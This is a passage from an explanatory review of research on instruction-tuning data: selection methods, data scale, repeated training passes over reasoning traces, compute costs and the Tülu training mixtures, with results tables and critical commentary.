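| 30% | 15,600 | 40.77 |
| 50% | 26,000 | 39.57 |
| 100% | 52,002 | 37.95 |

Chance may have raised the score at the 15% peak, which the paper treats as an optimal data scale. The peak is less than half a point above the score with 520 examples, and adding the next 2,600 examples seems to lower the score by 2.7 points, which is suspiciously abrupt. The gradual decline towards the full pool is more convincing.

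The Alpaca data probably causes much of that decline, because its responses are short and come from an OpenAI model older than LLaMA-3.1. The model scored 55.8 on MMLU after training on 1% of the pool (520 examples) and 43.3 after training on all of it. Every run lasted three epochs, or about 12 updates for the 1% subset and 1,200 for the full pool. The larger runs therefore added lower-ranked examples and also trained for much longer on weak responses.

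Such a peak is the point after which the next examples in the ranking do more harm than good. In a pool ten times as large with the same mix of good and bad examples, the best 15% would contain 78,000 examples instead of 7,800. The peak also depends on the dataset and the base model. On WizardLM, a pool of 70,000 examples that are more complex, LLaMA-3.1-8B did best with 5%. On Alpaca, LLaMA-2-7B did best with 1% and scored slightly lower with 15% than with the whole pool.

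### Six methods on two large pools

Xia and colleagues tested whether selection still works on the kind of pool developers use. The two pools were OpenHermes-2.5, which combines 16 sources, and WildChat, from which they took over 440,000 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. They left out methods that need an outside model such as GPT-4 to rate every example, because of the cost, and used each of six other methods to select 10,000 examples. The scores are averages over tests of reasoning, mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction following.

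| Method | Which examples it favours | Llama-3-8B, OpenHermes | Llama-3-8B, WildChat | Qwen2-7B, OpenHermes | Qwen2-7B, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, five draws | None | 51.6–54.0 | 52.8–54.4 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.5–59.6 |
| LESS | Those whose effect on the parameters resembles that of a target set | 50.8 | 53.5 | 55.5 | 53.8 |
| IFD | Those whose response is hard to predict even with the instruction | 48.7 | 53.1 | 55.1 | 57.4 |
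| SelectIT | Those the model rates highly and with confidence | 51.8 | 51.2 | 58.0 | 58.7 |
| Cross-entropy | Those the model predicts worst | 47.6 | 54.1 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| DiverseEvol | Those farthest from examples already chosen | 53.5 | 52.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| ZIP | Those that make the set hard to compress | 52.9 | 54.6 | 58.8 | 60.5 |
| Whole pool | All | 57.2 | 54.6 | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Of the 24 results, 5 beat the best of five random draws and 10 fell below the worst. A method no different from random selection would do each about one time in six, or 4 times in 24, so there were about as many wins as chance would produce, but many more losses.

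Xia and colleagues also ran a significance test and found no method significantly better than random selection. That test is weaker evidence because it seems to pool scores from different benchmarks. A model may score 80 on one benchmark and 35 on another, and differences that large would make a consistent 2-point gain very hard to detect.

Training on the whole pool worked as well as or better than training on any of these subsets, the reverse of the Alpaca results. Much of the whole pool's lead with Llama on OpenHermes came from mathematics, where the model scored 73.2% on GSM8K after training on the whole pool and at most 59.7% after training on a random 10,000 examples. OpenHermes includes a large set of mathematics problems, and mathematics also improved most steadily in the experiments on single abilities.

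The scores often measured something other than quality. IFD divides the model's loss on a response when it sees the instruction by its loss when it sees the response alone:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q, A) = \frac{L(A \mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

If the instruction reduces the loss from 2.0 to 1.0, the ratio is 0.5. If it reduces the loss only to 1.9, the ratio is 0.95, and the example counts as difficult and therefore useful under IFD. But a response that doesn't fit its instruction will also have a high ratio. Xia and colleagues found that short texts tend to get extreme values, and the instructions selected from OpenHermes using IFD averaged only 42 tokens.

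They then tried choosing the highest-scoring examples within clusters of similar ones, which, like QDIT, aims to combine quality and diversity. With Llama on OpenHermes, this raised the cross-entropy method's score from 47.6 to 52.5. They conclude that diversity matters more than quality. Clustering made up some of the loss from narrow selection, but all four quality-based methods still scored below the average random draw with either base model.

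Some methods may have suffered from the adaptations needed to run them on large pools. LESS normally selects examples that resemble a particular task, but here it was given 1,000 random examples from the pool as its target. DiverseEvol normally adds one example at a time, which would have needed more than a terabyte of memory, so the team had it choose each round's examples all at once. With 50,000 examples, this version beat every random draw from both pools for Qwen, but did worse than every random draw from WildChat for Llama.

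### Selecting for known tasks from millions of examples

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a method that did beat random selection at scale, though it selects for relevance more than quality. They gathered 5.8 million examples from the source datasets of Tülu 2, an openly documented family of tuned models, without the usual downsampling. Most of the examples came from FLAN and OpenOrca, so the team also drew balanced samples for the random control, with equal numbers from each source where possible.

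Their method, RDS+, runs every example through a language model and turns the internal activations into one vector per example. It then picks the examples whose vectors are closest to those of a few sample questions from the target task. The "Embed" methods do the same with a separate model built for comparing texts, and the perplexity methods pick examples with high or mid-range loss. The table shows Llama-2-7B's average score on seven tests. The first two score columns use a separate model for each test, and the last column uses one model for all seven.

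| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| Embed (GTR) | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Embed (NV) | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| LESS | 44.2 | – | – |
| Middling perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |

LESS ranked second on the small pool but required too much compute to run on the large one. Embed (GTR) matched random selection on the small pool and ranked second on the large one. At 326,000 examples, only Embed (GTR) and RDS+ beat balanced random selection. RDS+ also beat the human-curated Tülu 2 mixture of the same size, which scored 49.5.

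Several methods did worse when they selected from a larger pool, probably because the top 10,000 examples of 5.8 million have more extreme scores than the top 10,000 of 200,000. A larger pool supplies better matches if the score measures closeness to the task, but more garbled or eccentric text if it measures how badly the model predicts a text.

The advantage of RDS+ depends on having sample problems from the tests. More than half its lead over balanced random selection at 326,000 examples came from GSM8K, for which it had eight sample problems. Ivison and colleagues checked this dependence by replacing the samples with questions from Arena Hard, a collection of difficult user requests. On the Tülu 2 pool, the average score barely fell, from 50.9 to 50.4. They then repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and 939,000 examples from the newer Tülu 3 pool. RDS+ scored 76.1 with samples from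 the tests and 67.3 with Arena Hard questions, while balanced random selection scored 74.7. The method can therefore do considerably worse than random selection if the sample questions don't represent the model's eventual tasks.

A model trained on 326,000 examples selected by RDS+, 6% of the Tülu 2 pool, scored within 0.1 point of one trained on the whole pool. Selecting more than a million examples gave better results than using the whole pool. Most of the pool was therefore redundant for these seven tests, but the best-performing selections were still hundreds of times larger than LIMA's training set.

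### Perplexity as a predictor across datasets

Harada and colleagues looked for which properties of a dataset predict how much it will improve a model. Across more than 1,000 tuned models, perplexity on the training text was the most consistent predictor, and it often did better than surface similarity between the training data and the benchmark. Some pairings of training data and test worked well on every base model, but others depended on the model, so a ranking of datasets from one model may not hold for another.

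The poor results of selecting by perplexity do not necessarily contradict this finding, because those methods usually chose the examples with the highest perplexity. In Yang, Dong and colleagues' comparison, training on the Alpaca examples with the lowest perplexity gave an average score of 41.3, slightly above the 40.5 from a random sample, while training on those with the highest gave 36.8. Perplexity may also be better at ranking whole datasets than single examples, because averaging over a dataset reduces the effect of unusual examples.

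### When scoring costs more than it saves

Random selection costs nothing, while the other methods have to process the pool before training begins. Xia and colleagues abandoned one method because scoring would have taken over 2,000 hours on 40 processors built for AI work. Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, added this cost to the cost of training:

$$C(k) = ck + \sum_{x \in D} C_v(x)$$

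Here $k$ is the number of selected examples, $c$ is the compute needed to train on one of them, and $C_v(x)$ is the compute needed to score example $x$. The sum covers the whole pool $D$, so scoring takes the same compute whether the developer keeps 1% of the examples or half of them.

If a developer trains for one epoch on 5% of a 100-million-token pool, about the size Yin and Rush used, their compute estimates give the totals below, in units of $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations. The perplexity method and LESS both use a 7-billion-parameter model for scoring.

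| Selection | Scoring | Total, training a 7B model | Total, training a 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Small embedding model | 0.04 | 0.28 | 2.6 |
| Perplexity | 1.53 | 1.76 | 4.0 |
| LESS | 8.27 | 8.50 | 10.8 |
| None, training on the whole pool | 0 | 4.69 | 50.3 |

Compared with training on the whole pool, using LESS to discard 95% of the data almost doubles the compute needed for the 7-billion-parameter model but cuts it by nearly four fifths for the 70-billion-parameter model. With three epochs of training, LESS would also save compute for the smaller model, using 9.0 units instead of 14.1.

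Yin and Rush trained over 600 models to test whether better data selection justifies the compute it requires. LESS usually gave the best results for a fixed amount of training data. For a fixed amount of total compute, simpler methods that match words or embeddings did better with models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, while perplexity and LESS became worthwhile at 70 billion. The fitted curves suggest that the trained model should be about five times as large as the scoring model for perplexity and ten times as large for LESS. Developers can also reuse the gradients from LESS for several tasks, but with 7-billion-parameter models it took 20 tasks for this to make LESS the better use of compute.

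By Ivison and colleagues' formulas, scoring 5.8 million examples with RDS+ takes as much compute as training on about 1.9 million for two epochs. Selecting only 10,000 examples this way and training on them therefore takes nearly 200 times as much compute as training on a random 10,000. They found that RDS+ was worth the extra compute only when they selected about 326,000 examples or more. *Computational Budget Should Be Considered in Data Selection* (2025) makes the compute limit part of the selection problem, so its algorithm determines how many examples to use as well as which ones.

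### Selection experiments in 2026

Newer methods still often target small subsets. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) focuses on selecting about 1,350 examples from a pool of 270,000, and also tests subsets of up to 5% of the pool. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) selects examples that help a model follow difficult instructions when included in its prompt. Models trained on the selected 10% beat models trained on the full pool in pairwise judging and on nearly all benchmarks. The pools include Alpaca-GPT4, which shares Alpaca's prompts, so part of the gain could come from using less data, as it did for RICo.

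*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) is better designed to separate these effects. It selects 10,000 examples from each of three pools of 52,000 to 100,000, uses a random sample and the whole pool as controls, and averages five runs. The two models it trains, LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been instruction-tuned. On all three pools, one model scored 1.1 to 1.6 points higher when trained on the whole pool than on the random sample, while the other scored 0.7 to 2.7 points higher with the random sample. Cutting a pool to 10,000 examples can therefore help one model and hurt another even when the examples are chosen at random.

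## Experiments with long reasoning traces and repeated data

A few hundred to a few thousand long worked solutions can greatly improve a model's scores on competition mathematics if the model trains on them many times. With the number of training updates fixed, repeating a small set worked better than a single pass over a much larger one. But in that comparison, the model is undertrained on the larger set. When models trained for the same number of passes on small and large sets, more examples still helped if a capable model had written them.

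### Training on reasoning traces

In an ordinary instruction dataset, the response to a mathematics problem may be a few lines of working. In a reasoning dataset it is a long trace, in which a model tries an approach, checks it, perhaps abandons it and only then answers. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, write such a response as

$$y = [r; a]$$

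where $r$ is the reasoning and $a$ is the final answer. The loss is the same as in other supervised fine-tuning, so nearly all of it comes from the reasoning. In a trace of 5,000 tokens with a 10-token answer, the answer makes up 0.2% of what the model practises.

A reasoning dataset with few examples can still contain many tokens. A thousand traces of 5,000 tokens contain 5 million response tokens, about seven times as many as LIMA's 1,000 examples do.

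Trace length also affects the results. Most of the research that Yu and colleagues review finds that longer traces work better, and one group found that length mattered more than problem difficulty. Another found that accuracy rises with length up to a point and then falls, and that the best length is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable models. If one reasoning dataset beats another, the length of its traces may explain the difference as much as their number or quality.

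### A thousand traces in early 2025

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality. They also controlled how long the tuned model reasoned, a technique they call budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, they cut it off and made the model answer. To extend it, they added the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop, which often led it to correct a mistake.

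The model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics by up to 27%. On the 2024 AIME problems, it scored 50% without budget forcing and 57% with it. AIME has 30 problems a year, so the extra thinking raised the score by about two problems. A later version, s1.1, replaced the original traces from Google's Gemini with traces from DeepSeek-R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

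*LIMO* ("less is more", 2025) also argues for small reasoning sets. It assumes that the base model already has the knowledge it needs, so a few good demonstrations can show it how to use that knowledge. This applies the superficial alignment hypothesis to reasoning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the s1 model, also concludes from the 1,000 examples that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights".

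That conclusion is too strong for the s1 experiment, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had already been instruction-tuned before it was trained on the 1,000 traces. Starting from a base model would not fully solve the problem, since recent base models may have been trained on instructions and worked solutions late in pretraining. Kopiczko and colleagues describe a separate stage, called mid-training, in which developers train a model on curated text to extend its abilities before any fine-tuning. If this text includes worked solutions, a small set of traces may bring back a way of solving problems that the model already learned from much more data.

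A developer who has such a model can still benefit from a small set of traces. But the result wouldn't show that 1,000 traces can teach reasoning to a model pretrained only on ordinary text. A better test would be to tune two base models that differ only in whether their pretraining included worked solutions.

The small-set experiments also relied on repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues report that the s1 team trained for 5 epochs and the LIMO team for 15. Developers with large datasets tend to train for fewer epochs. Olmo 3's developers trained for two epochs on more than 2 million examples, and DeepSeek-R1's trained for two or three on their own large set. Some of the apparent benefit of careful selection may have come from repeating the same traces.

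### New problems or new solutions

A developer can enlarge a reasoning dataset by collecting new problems or by having a teacher model write several solutions to each existing one. Generating more solutions is easier when good problems are scarce, but each added solution contributes less new information. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) and *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) both treat the number of responses per prompt as a separate choice from the number of prompts. The data-scaling curves in *OpenThoughts* run to 1.2 million examples.

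How much new solutions help depends on the model. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment on grade-school mathematics, new solutions helped LLaMA-7B far more than LLaMA-65B. Repeated passes provide even less new information, since the model sees the same solution to the same problem again, yet they can help a surprising amount.

### Thirty-two passes over 1,600 traces

Kopiczko and colleagues tested repetition on the base models Olmo3-7B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B. Their traces came from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and covered mathematics, code, precise instructions and general conversation. They left out traces longer than 10,000 tokens, then drew sets of 200 to 51,200 examples, each containing all the smaller ones.

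Every update used a single example, and no run had more than 51,200 updates. The team chose each model's learning rate by trying several on one pass over the largest set, then kept it for all other runs. If anything, this choice favoured the largest set.

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the science test GPQA. Every row uses the same number of training updates.

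| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 25,600 | 22.6 | 18.9 | 16.2 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 21.8 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 64 | 800 | 38.9 | 34.4 | 18.7 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

Olmo3-7B averaged 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 traces and 17% after one pass over 51,200. Its score barely changed between 16 passes over 3,200 traces and 128 passes over 400. Qwen3-4B did best with 8 passes over 6,400 traces, and its score fell by more than half with more passes over fewer traces. All three models still did better after 128 passes over 400 traces than after one pass over 51,200.

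The improvement coincided with memorisation. Kopiczko and colleagues measured token accuracy, which is how often the model's top prediction matched the next token in a training response. For Olmo3-7B, it was 76% after one pass, 92% after 8 and 100% after 32. They suggest adding passes until token accuracy approaches 100%, because scores stop improving at about that point.

Qwen3-4B's score peaked when its token accuracy was 96%. By 16 passes, token accuracy had reached 99.9% but the score had dropped by 3 points, so waiting for full memorisation would have meant stopping too late. Kopiczko and colleagues observe that the smaller model memorises faster. However, it also trained at 1.5 times the learning rate of the other two models, so size may not be the only reason.

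### Learning to finish an answer

Many of the single-pass model's attempts failed because it never finished them. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its attempts after one pass over the largest set, compared with about 89% after 32 passes over a smaller one. Each attempt could run to 30,000 tokens, three times the length of the longest training trace. An attempt that reached this limit had no final answer and counted as wrong.

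Kopiczko and colleagues give a separate breakdown for GPQA, on which Olmo3-7B made 792 attempts:

| Training | Attempts finished | Correct, among finished attempts | Correct, among all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pass over 51,200 | 244 | 43% | 13% |
| 4 passes over 12,800 | 488 | 46% | 28% |
| 16 passes over 3,200 | 781 | 41% | 40% |

Accuracy among finished attempts hardly changed, so the model seems to have improved on this test mainly by finishing its reasoning more often. But the finished attempts in the three rows may not be equally hard, because a model that finishes three attempts in ten probably finishes the easier questions. If the 16-pass model kept almost the same accuracy while also answering harder questions, its reasoning may have improved too. Comparing the models only on questions that both finished would help separate the two effects.

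Kopiczko and colleagues think that repetition helps a model learn to conclude a long chain of reasoning. Each run processed 51,200 complete traces, so the number of conclusions seen in training can't explain the difference. Seeing the same conclusions again was apparently more useful than seeing new ones. Budget forcing, as in s1, might recover some of the single-pass model's lost score without further training, because it would at least make the model answer at the limit.

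### Why the result doesn't show that small sets are better

The update limit allowed only one pass over the 51,200 traces, after which Olmo3-7B still mispredicted a quarter of the training tokens. The model trained on 1,600 traces had memorised them after the same number of updates. Comparing two fully trained models would need about 32 passes over the large set as well, or 1.6 million updates. The experiment is good evidence about how to use a small amount of compute, but it can't show that a model learns more from 1,600 traces than from 51,200 when a developer trains long enough on each set.

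Other runs in the same work suggest that training on the larger set would give higher scores. Kopiczko and colleagues generated long solutions to mathematics problems with two teacher models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B, and trained Olmo3-7B on each teacher's solutions. The table compares runs that have the same number of passes but differ by a factor of four in the number of examples. The scores are averages over the same three tests.

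| Passes | Distinct examples | 0.6B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 800, then 3,200 | 11.4, then 10.4 | 25.4, then 33.3 |
| 16 | 400, then 1,600 | 20.6, then 20.8 | 26.1, then 35.5 |
| 32 | 200, then 800 | 21.6, then 20.2 | 24.5, then 30.1 |

With the stronger teacher, four times as many examples raised the average by 6 to 9 points. With the weaker teacher, they barely changed the average or lowered it slightly. Training on the larger sets also took four times as many updates, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples. But the longer runs with the weaker teacher gained nothing, so extra training was not enough by itself. The point at which more data stops helping therefore depends on which model wrote it, as it did for the error-filled mathematics answers from ChatGPT in Ji and colleagues' experiment.

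All these runs are also far smaller than those in a full training pipeline. Two passes over Olmo 3's 2 million examples amount to at least 4 million example passes, nearly 80 times the largest run here. In a run that long, a model may learn to finish its answers well before the end, and repetition would then help much less.

### Wrong solutions, weak teachers and small students

The teacher's strength mattered more than whether its answers were correct. Kopiczko and colleagues divided the 8B teacher's traces by whether the final answer was correct, then trained one Olmo3-7B model on 400 correct traces and another on 400 wrong ones, with 16 passes over each set. The model trained on wrong traces scored higher on AIME 2024 (40.0% versus 37.3%) and GPQA (29.3% versus 23.4%), but slightly lower on AIME 2025 (33.3% versus 34.2%).

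The likely explanation is that the teacher failed on harder problems, and attempts at hard problems are useful training data even when the answer is wrong. A trace can also contain many sound steps before the mistake that makes its answer wrong. Yu and colleagues cite a related result in which solutions paraphrased by a language model, some with errors, were better training data than handwritten ones. A filter that keeps only correct traces may therefore discard some of the most useful problems. This doesn't mean that errors help. Testing that would require comparing correct and incorrect traces for the same problems.

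Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repeated passes bring out abilities the model already has. The GPQA breakdown supports this, since learning to finish an answer adds no knowledge of science. But the content of the traces must have mattered too, because Olmo3-7B's best average in these runs was 21.6% with the 0.6B teacher and 35.5% with the 8B teacher. If the model had learned only to finish its answers, the two scores should have been about equal.

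*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that a stronger teacher isn't always better for a small model. It tested students from the Qwen2.5 family (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) and the Llama family (1 to 70 billion). One experiment compared long traces from QwQ-32B-Preview with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Both teachers have 32 billion parameters, which makes it easier to attribute a difference to the style of the traces. Other experiments compared a large teacher with a small one from the same family, such as the 72-billion-parameter and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

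This is compatible with the result for Olmo3-7B, whose better teacher was only slightly larger than itself. Qwen3-4B also gained a lot from long traces, rising from 8.4% to 29.1% as repetition increased, so a model with only 4 billion parameters can learn from them. For even smaller models, developers may do better to look for simpler solutions than to collect more long ones.

### Fresh examples and repeated examples on business tasks

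O'Neill and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen and Llama models for one, two, four and eight epochs on 5,000 examples of customer tasks such as leasing and support, without reasoning traces. Validation loss was lowest after about two epochs and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks. But the automatic judge's task scores held steady or rose through all eight epochs. The paper's introduction gives a more cautious account of the same experiment, in which judged quality did not improve after two epochs.

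New examples lowered the loss more than repeating the same 5,000 did, and a larger set lowered it further. Going from 10,000 to 15,000 examples lowered the loss in all 18 comparisons, by 5.9% on average. Both sizes ran for one, two and four passes, so the larger set also meant more updates, which may explain some of the gain. Even with more data, four passes still gave a higher loss than the best one- or two-pass run.

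The judged scores are less informative about fresh data. In the runs with 10,000 and 15,000 examples, the judge scored only 50 responses for each model. If about half pass, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so a useful improvement could go unnoticed.

Kopiczko and colleagues also found that validation loss rose with repetition while test scores improved. In either setting, a developer who stopped training at the lowest validation loss might stop too early.

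Repeating the data for the business tasks made models worse at following explicit instructions, which IFEval tests. The untuned 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.78 on IFEval. After full fine-tuning on the support data, it scored 0.73 with two passes and 0.34 with eight. If a customer later changed the instructions, the tuned model might no longer follow them well. With larger datasets, IFEval scores also fell between one and four passes in 10 of 12 cases, by 0.15 on average.

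Kopiczko and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeating 200 traces caused less forgetting than one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates. They measured forgetting with MMLU by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. A model could retain the factual knowledge that MMLU tests and still become worse at obeying a word limit. The comparisons also differ, because O'Neill and colleagues' models received more updates with every added pass.

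Some of the damage may come from the length of training rather than from repeating examples. O'Neill and colleagues reran one eight-pass run without the usual gradual reduction in learning rate. The validation loss was nearly the same (0.13 compared with 0.14), but the IFEval score was 0.15 instead of 0.39. This suggests that keeping the learning rate high for a long time causes part of the harm, though the size of the effect is uncertain because there was only one such run.

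### Software agents and a plateau at 48,000 examples

Reasoning traces for software work also include actions. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct to fix reported problems in real programs. Each training example is a trajectory, the full record of one attempt: the model's reasoning, the commands it ran, the files it changed and the computer's output. The loss covers the reasoning and commands but not the computer's output, so training teaches the model to decide what to do next.

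Two stronger teacher models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, made 3 to 12 attempts at each problem. The team discarded failed attempts, invalid commands and trajectories that were too long. They also dropped problems that the teachers always solved, which they considered trivial, or never solved, which they considered too hard to learn from.

They tested the models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 Python projects. A solution counts only if the changed program passes all the tests for that problem. As the training set grew from zero to 60,000 samples, the success rate rose from 6.2% to 57.8%, roughly log-linearly at first and with little gain after 48,000. The average attempt also got shorter, falling from about 115 steps to 94 and from 14,800 reasoning tokens to 12,700.

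It is unclear whether the 60,000 samples are all distinct. By the paper's count, 12,567 trajectories remained after filtering, and training ran for 5 epochs, which would make 62,835 samples, close to 60,000. If the horizontal axis counts repeated passes, the curve shows the effect of longer training on one dataset, and it flattens during the fourth pass. In that case, it would be little evidence on whether 48,000 different trajectories are enough.

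The starting score may also exaggerate the gain. The paper's comparison table lists the same 6.2% for the untuned model with OpenHands, a software framework that gives a model its tools, but the trained model used another framework, R2E-Gym. Some of the 52-point gain could therefore come from the tools, though probably not most of it.

Choosing problems of suitable difficulty seemed to help. The model solved 54.2% of the 500 test problems when trained on a random selection of successful trajectories, and 57.8% when the team removed training problems that were always or never solved. The difference is 18 problems, small enough that chance could explain a good part of it.

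Reinforcement learning improved the model beyond the plateau. Song, Huang and colleagues had the model make its own attempts and rewarded it when its program passed the tests, which raised the success rate to 61.4%. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model also improved, from 27.6% after supervised training on the teachers' examples to 33.4% after reinforcement learning.

### How more fine-tuning data could do harm

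In the experiments with strong teachers, adding examples never made a model much worse at the task it was learning. Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2026), in *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training*, explain mathematically how it could. They analyse a transformer with one simplified layer. Each prompt lists inputs $x$ and outputs $y = \langle w, x\rangle$, a weighted sum of the input's components, and the model has to work out the weights $w$.

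In pretraining, the inputs vary a lot in some directions and little in others, so the model learns some parts of the problem well and others poorly. Fine-tuning is meant to strengthen the weak parts. Its examples show a series of estimates that move towards the right answer, much as a reasoning trace does. When the fine-tuning loss reaches its minimum, the important part of the model is

$$\tilde{V}_* = -\eta\,\Omega\Phi^{\dagger} - \Gamma_0^{-1}(I - \Phi\Phi^{\dagger})$$

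Here $\Gamma_0^{-1}$ represents what the model learned in pretraining. The matrices $\Omega$ and $\Phi$ hold the answers and input information from the fine-tuning examples, and $\eta$ sets how far each estimate moves. $\Phi^{\dagger}$ is a generalised inverse of $\Phi$, and $\Phi\Phi^{\dagger}$ picks out the directions that the fine-tuning examples cover. In those directions the second term is zero, so the new examples completely replace what the model had learned. The pretrained solution remains in every other direction.

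Replacement does no harm if the fine-tuning data varies only in directions that pretraining covered poorly. Interference arises when the data also varies slightly in directions the model already handles well. Each added example then covers more of these directions, and the model replaces a good solution with one fitted to a very weak signal. More data still improves the directions that pretraining covered poorly, so total error can be lowest at a particular dataset size.

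Javanmard and colleagues calculated the error for a problem with 400 directions, 200 of them poorly learned, as the number of fine-tuning prompts grew from 50 to 2,000. With interference, the error fell, rose to a peak at about 400 prompts and then fell again. When interference was strong, the error stayed above its earlier minimum even with very large datasets. Without interference, the error still peaked, at 200 prompts. A temporary rise in error can therefore come from having about as many examples as directions to learn, and only strong interference makes a small dataset better than a very large one.

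The team found a similar downturn and upturn in test loss with a GPT-2-style model of 9.5 million parameters. That model also solved the weighted-sum problem and was trained without language data, so the results can't indicate an optimal number of reasoning traces. Javanmard and colleagues recommend small, high-quality fine-tuning sets and cite *s1* and *OpenThoughts* as evidence that practitioners prefer them. *OpenThoughts* is an odd choice because its curves extend to 1.2 million examples.

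Interference should be easiest to find in abilities that the fine-tuning data doesn't target. O'Neill and colleagues found that training on one business task lowered scores on the other three by between 0.05 and 0.44 relative to the untuned model. But they measured these losses after the longest runs, with 5,000 examples each time. Testing the theory would require increasing the number of distinct examples and checking whether the losses on the other tasks grow.

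## Open training recipes and why large mixtures keep raising benchmark scores

Developers who publish their training data generally report that larger and broader mixtures raise average benchmark scores, even though many individual abilities need only a modest number of examples. This is probably mainly because the average covers many skills, and each dataset added to a mixture improves one or two of them. On some tests, part of the gain comes from practice with the test's format. Leaked test questions seem to contribute less. The published recipes aren't enough to determine how much of the gain comes from copying the stronger models that wrote many of the responses.

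### Twelve datasets and two mixtures

Wang and colleagues tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each of twelve datasets separately, then on two mixtures. The first mixture combined four human-written datasets and had about 250,000 examples. The second added three datasets with responses from OpenAI's models, which brought the total to about 490,000. They called the models trained on the larger mixture Tülu.

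| Test | Untuned | Best single dataset | Larger mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 42.3 | 50.6 (Flan V2) | 49.3 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 14.5 | 40.0 (CoT, worked reasoning) | 40.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.3 | 41.9 (CoT) | 43.3 |
| Multilingual questions | 43.2 | 50.2 (Super-NaturalInstructions) | 45.6 |
| Code (HumanEval) | 28.6 | 36.6 (GPT4-Alpaca) | 35.9 |
| Chat win rate | – | 70.5 (ShareGPT) | 56.5 |

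The larger mixture came first on only two tests but had the best average, 45.2, compared with 42.0 for ShareGPT, the best single dataset. Each dataset had a serious weakness when used alone. For example, the model trained on CoT did very well in mathematics but won only 6% of its chat comparisons.

Six of the twelve datasets also lowered the mathematics score below that of the untuned model, and eight lowered the multilingual score. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model lost abilities that the training data rarely exercised. A mixture may therefore help partly because it exercises more of the base model's abilities.

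The mixture's advantage over ShareGPT alone shrank as the base model grew. These averages cover a wider set of test settings than the table above:

| LLaMA size | ShareGPT alone | Larger mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 27.6 | 33.1 |
| 13 billion | 35.2 | 37.9 |
| 30 billion | 44.6 | 44.9 |
| 65 billion | 48.1 | 47.0 |

At 65 billion parameters, the mixture leads by only 0.4 points on the six tests in the first table. Larger base models probably had less to gain from broad data, since tuning on the mixture raised MMLU by 13.3 points for the smallest model and by 0.5 for the largest.

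A better base model raised the average score about as much as a bigger one. After training on the same mixture, the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 38.3 on the six tests and the 13-billion-parameter version averaged 45.2. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which Meta pretrained on twice as many tokens as the original 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 45.7.

### Tülu 3: adding data for each weak skill

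*Tulu 3* (2024) began with Llama 3.1 trained on the older Tülu 2 mixture and looked for skills on which it lagged behind the best models. For each of these skills, the team collected data and kept whatever gave the best score on that skill, ignoring the other tests. They then combined these datasets and adjusted the mixture over several rounds. The final version has 939,344 prompts chosen from a collection of over 23 million, and 36% of them are in mathematics.

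Llama models with 8 billion parameters averaged 60.1 over twelve tests when trained on the new mixture and 48.3 when trained on the Tülu 2 mixture. The gains varied widely across tests. Scores rose from 42.3 to 72.8 on IFEval, which tests following explicit instructions, and from 14.0 to 31.5 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The MMLU score rose only from 61.8 to 62.1.

The developers tested the effect of quantity by training on smaller samples of the mixture, with each source's share unchanged. The average score kept rising up to the full mixture, with large gains on GSM8K. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fell as the data grew. The developers stopped at 939,344 prompts because they had set aside others for a later training stage, so the results don't show that the average had leveled off. If they trained on every sample for the standard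 two epochs, the larger samples also received more updates, up to about 14,700 for the full mixture.

They also removed one component at a time and retrained the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Component removed | Approximate number of examples | Average of 12 tests | Tests most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.1 | – |
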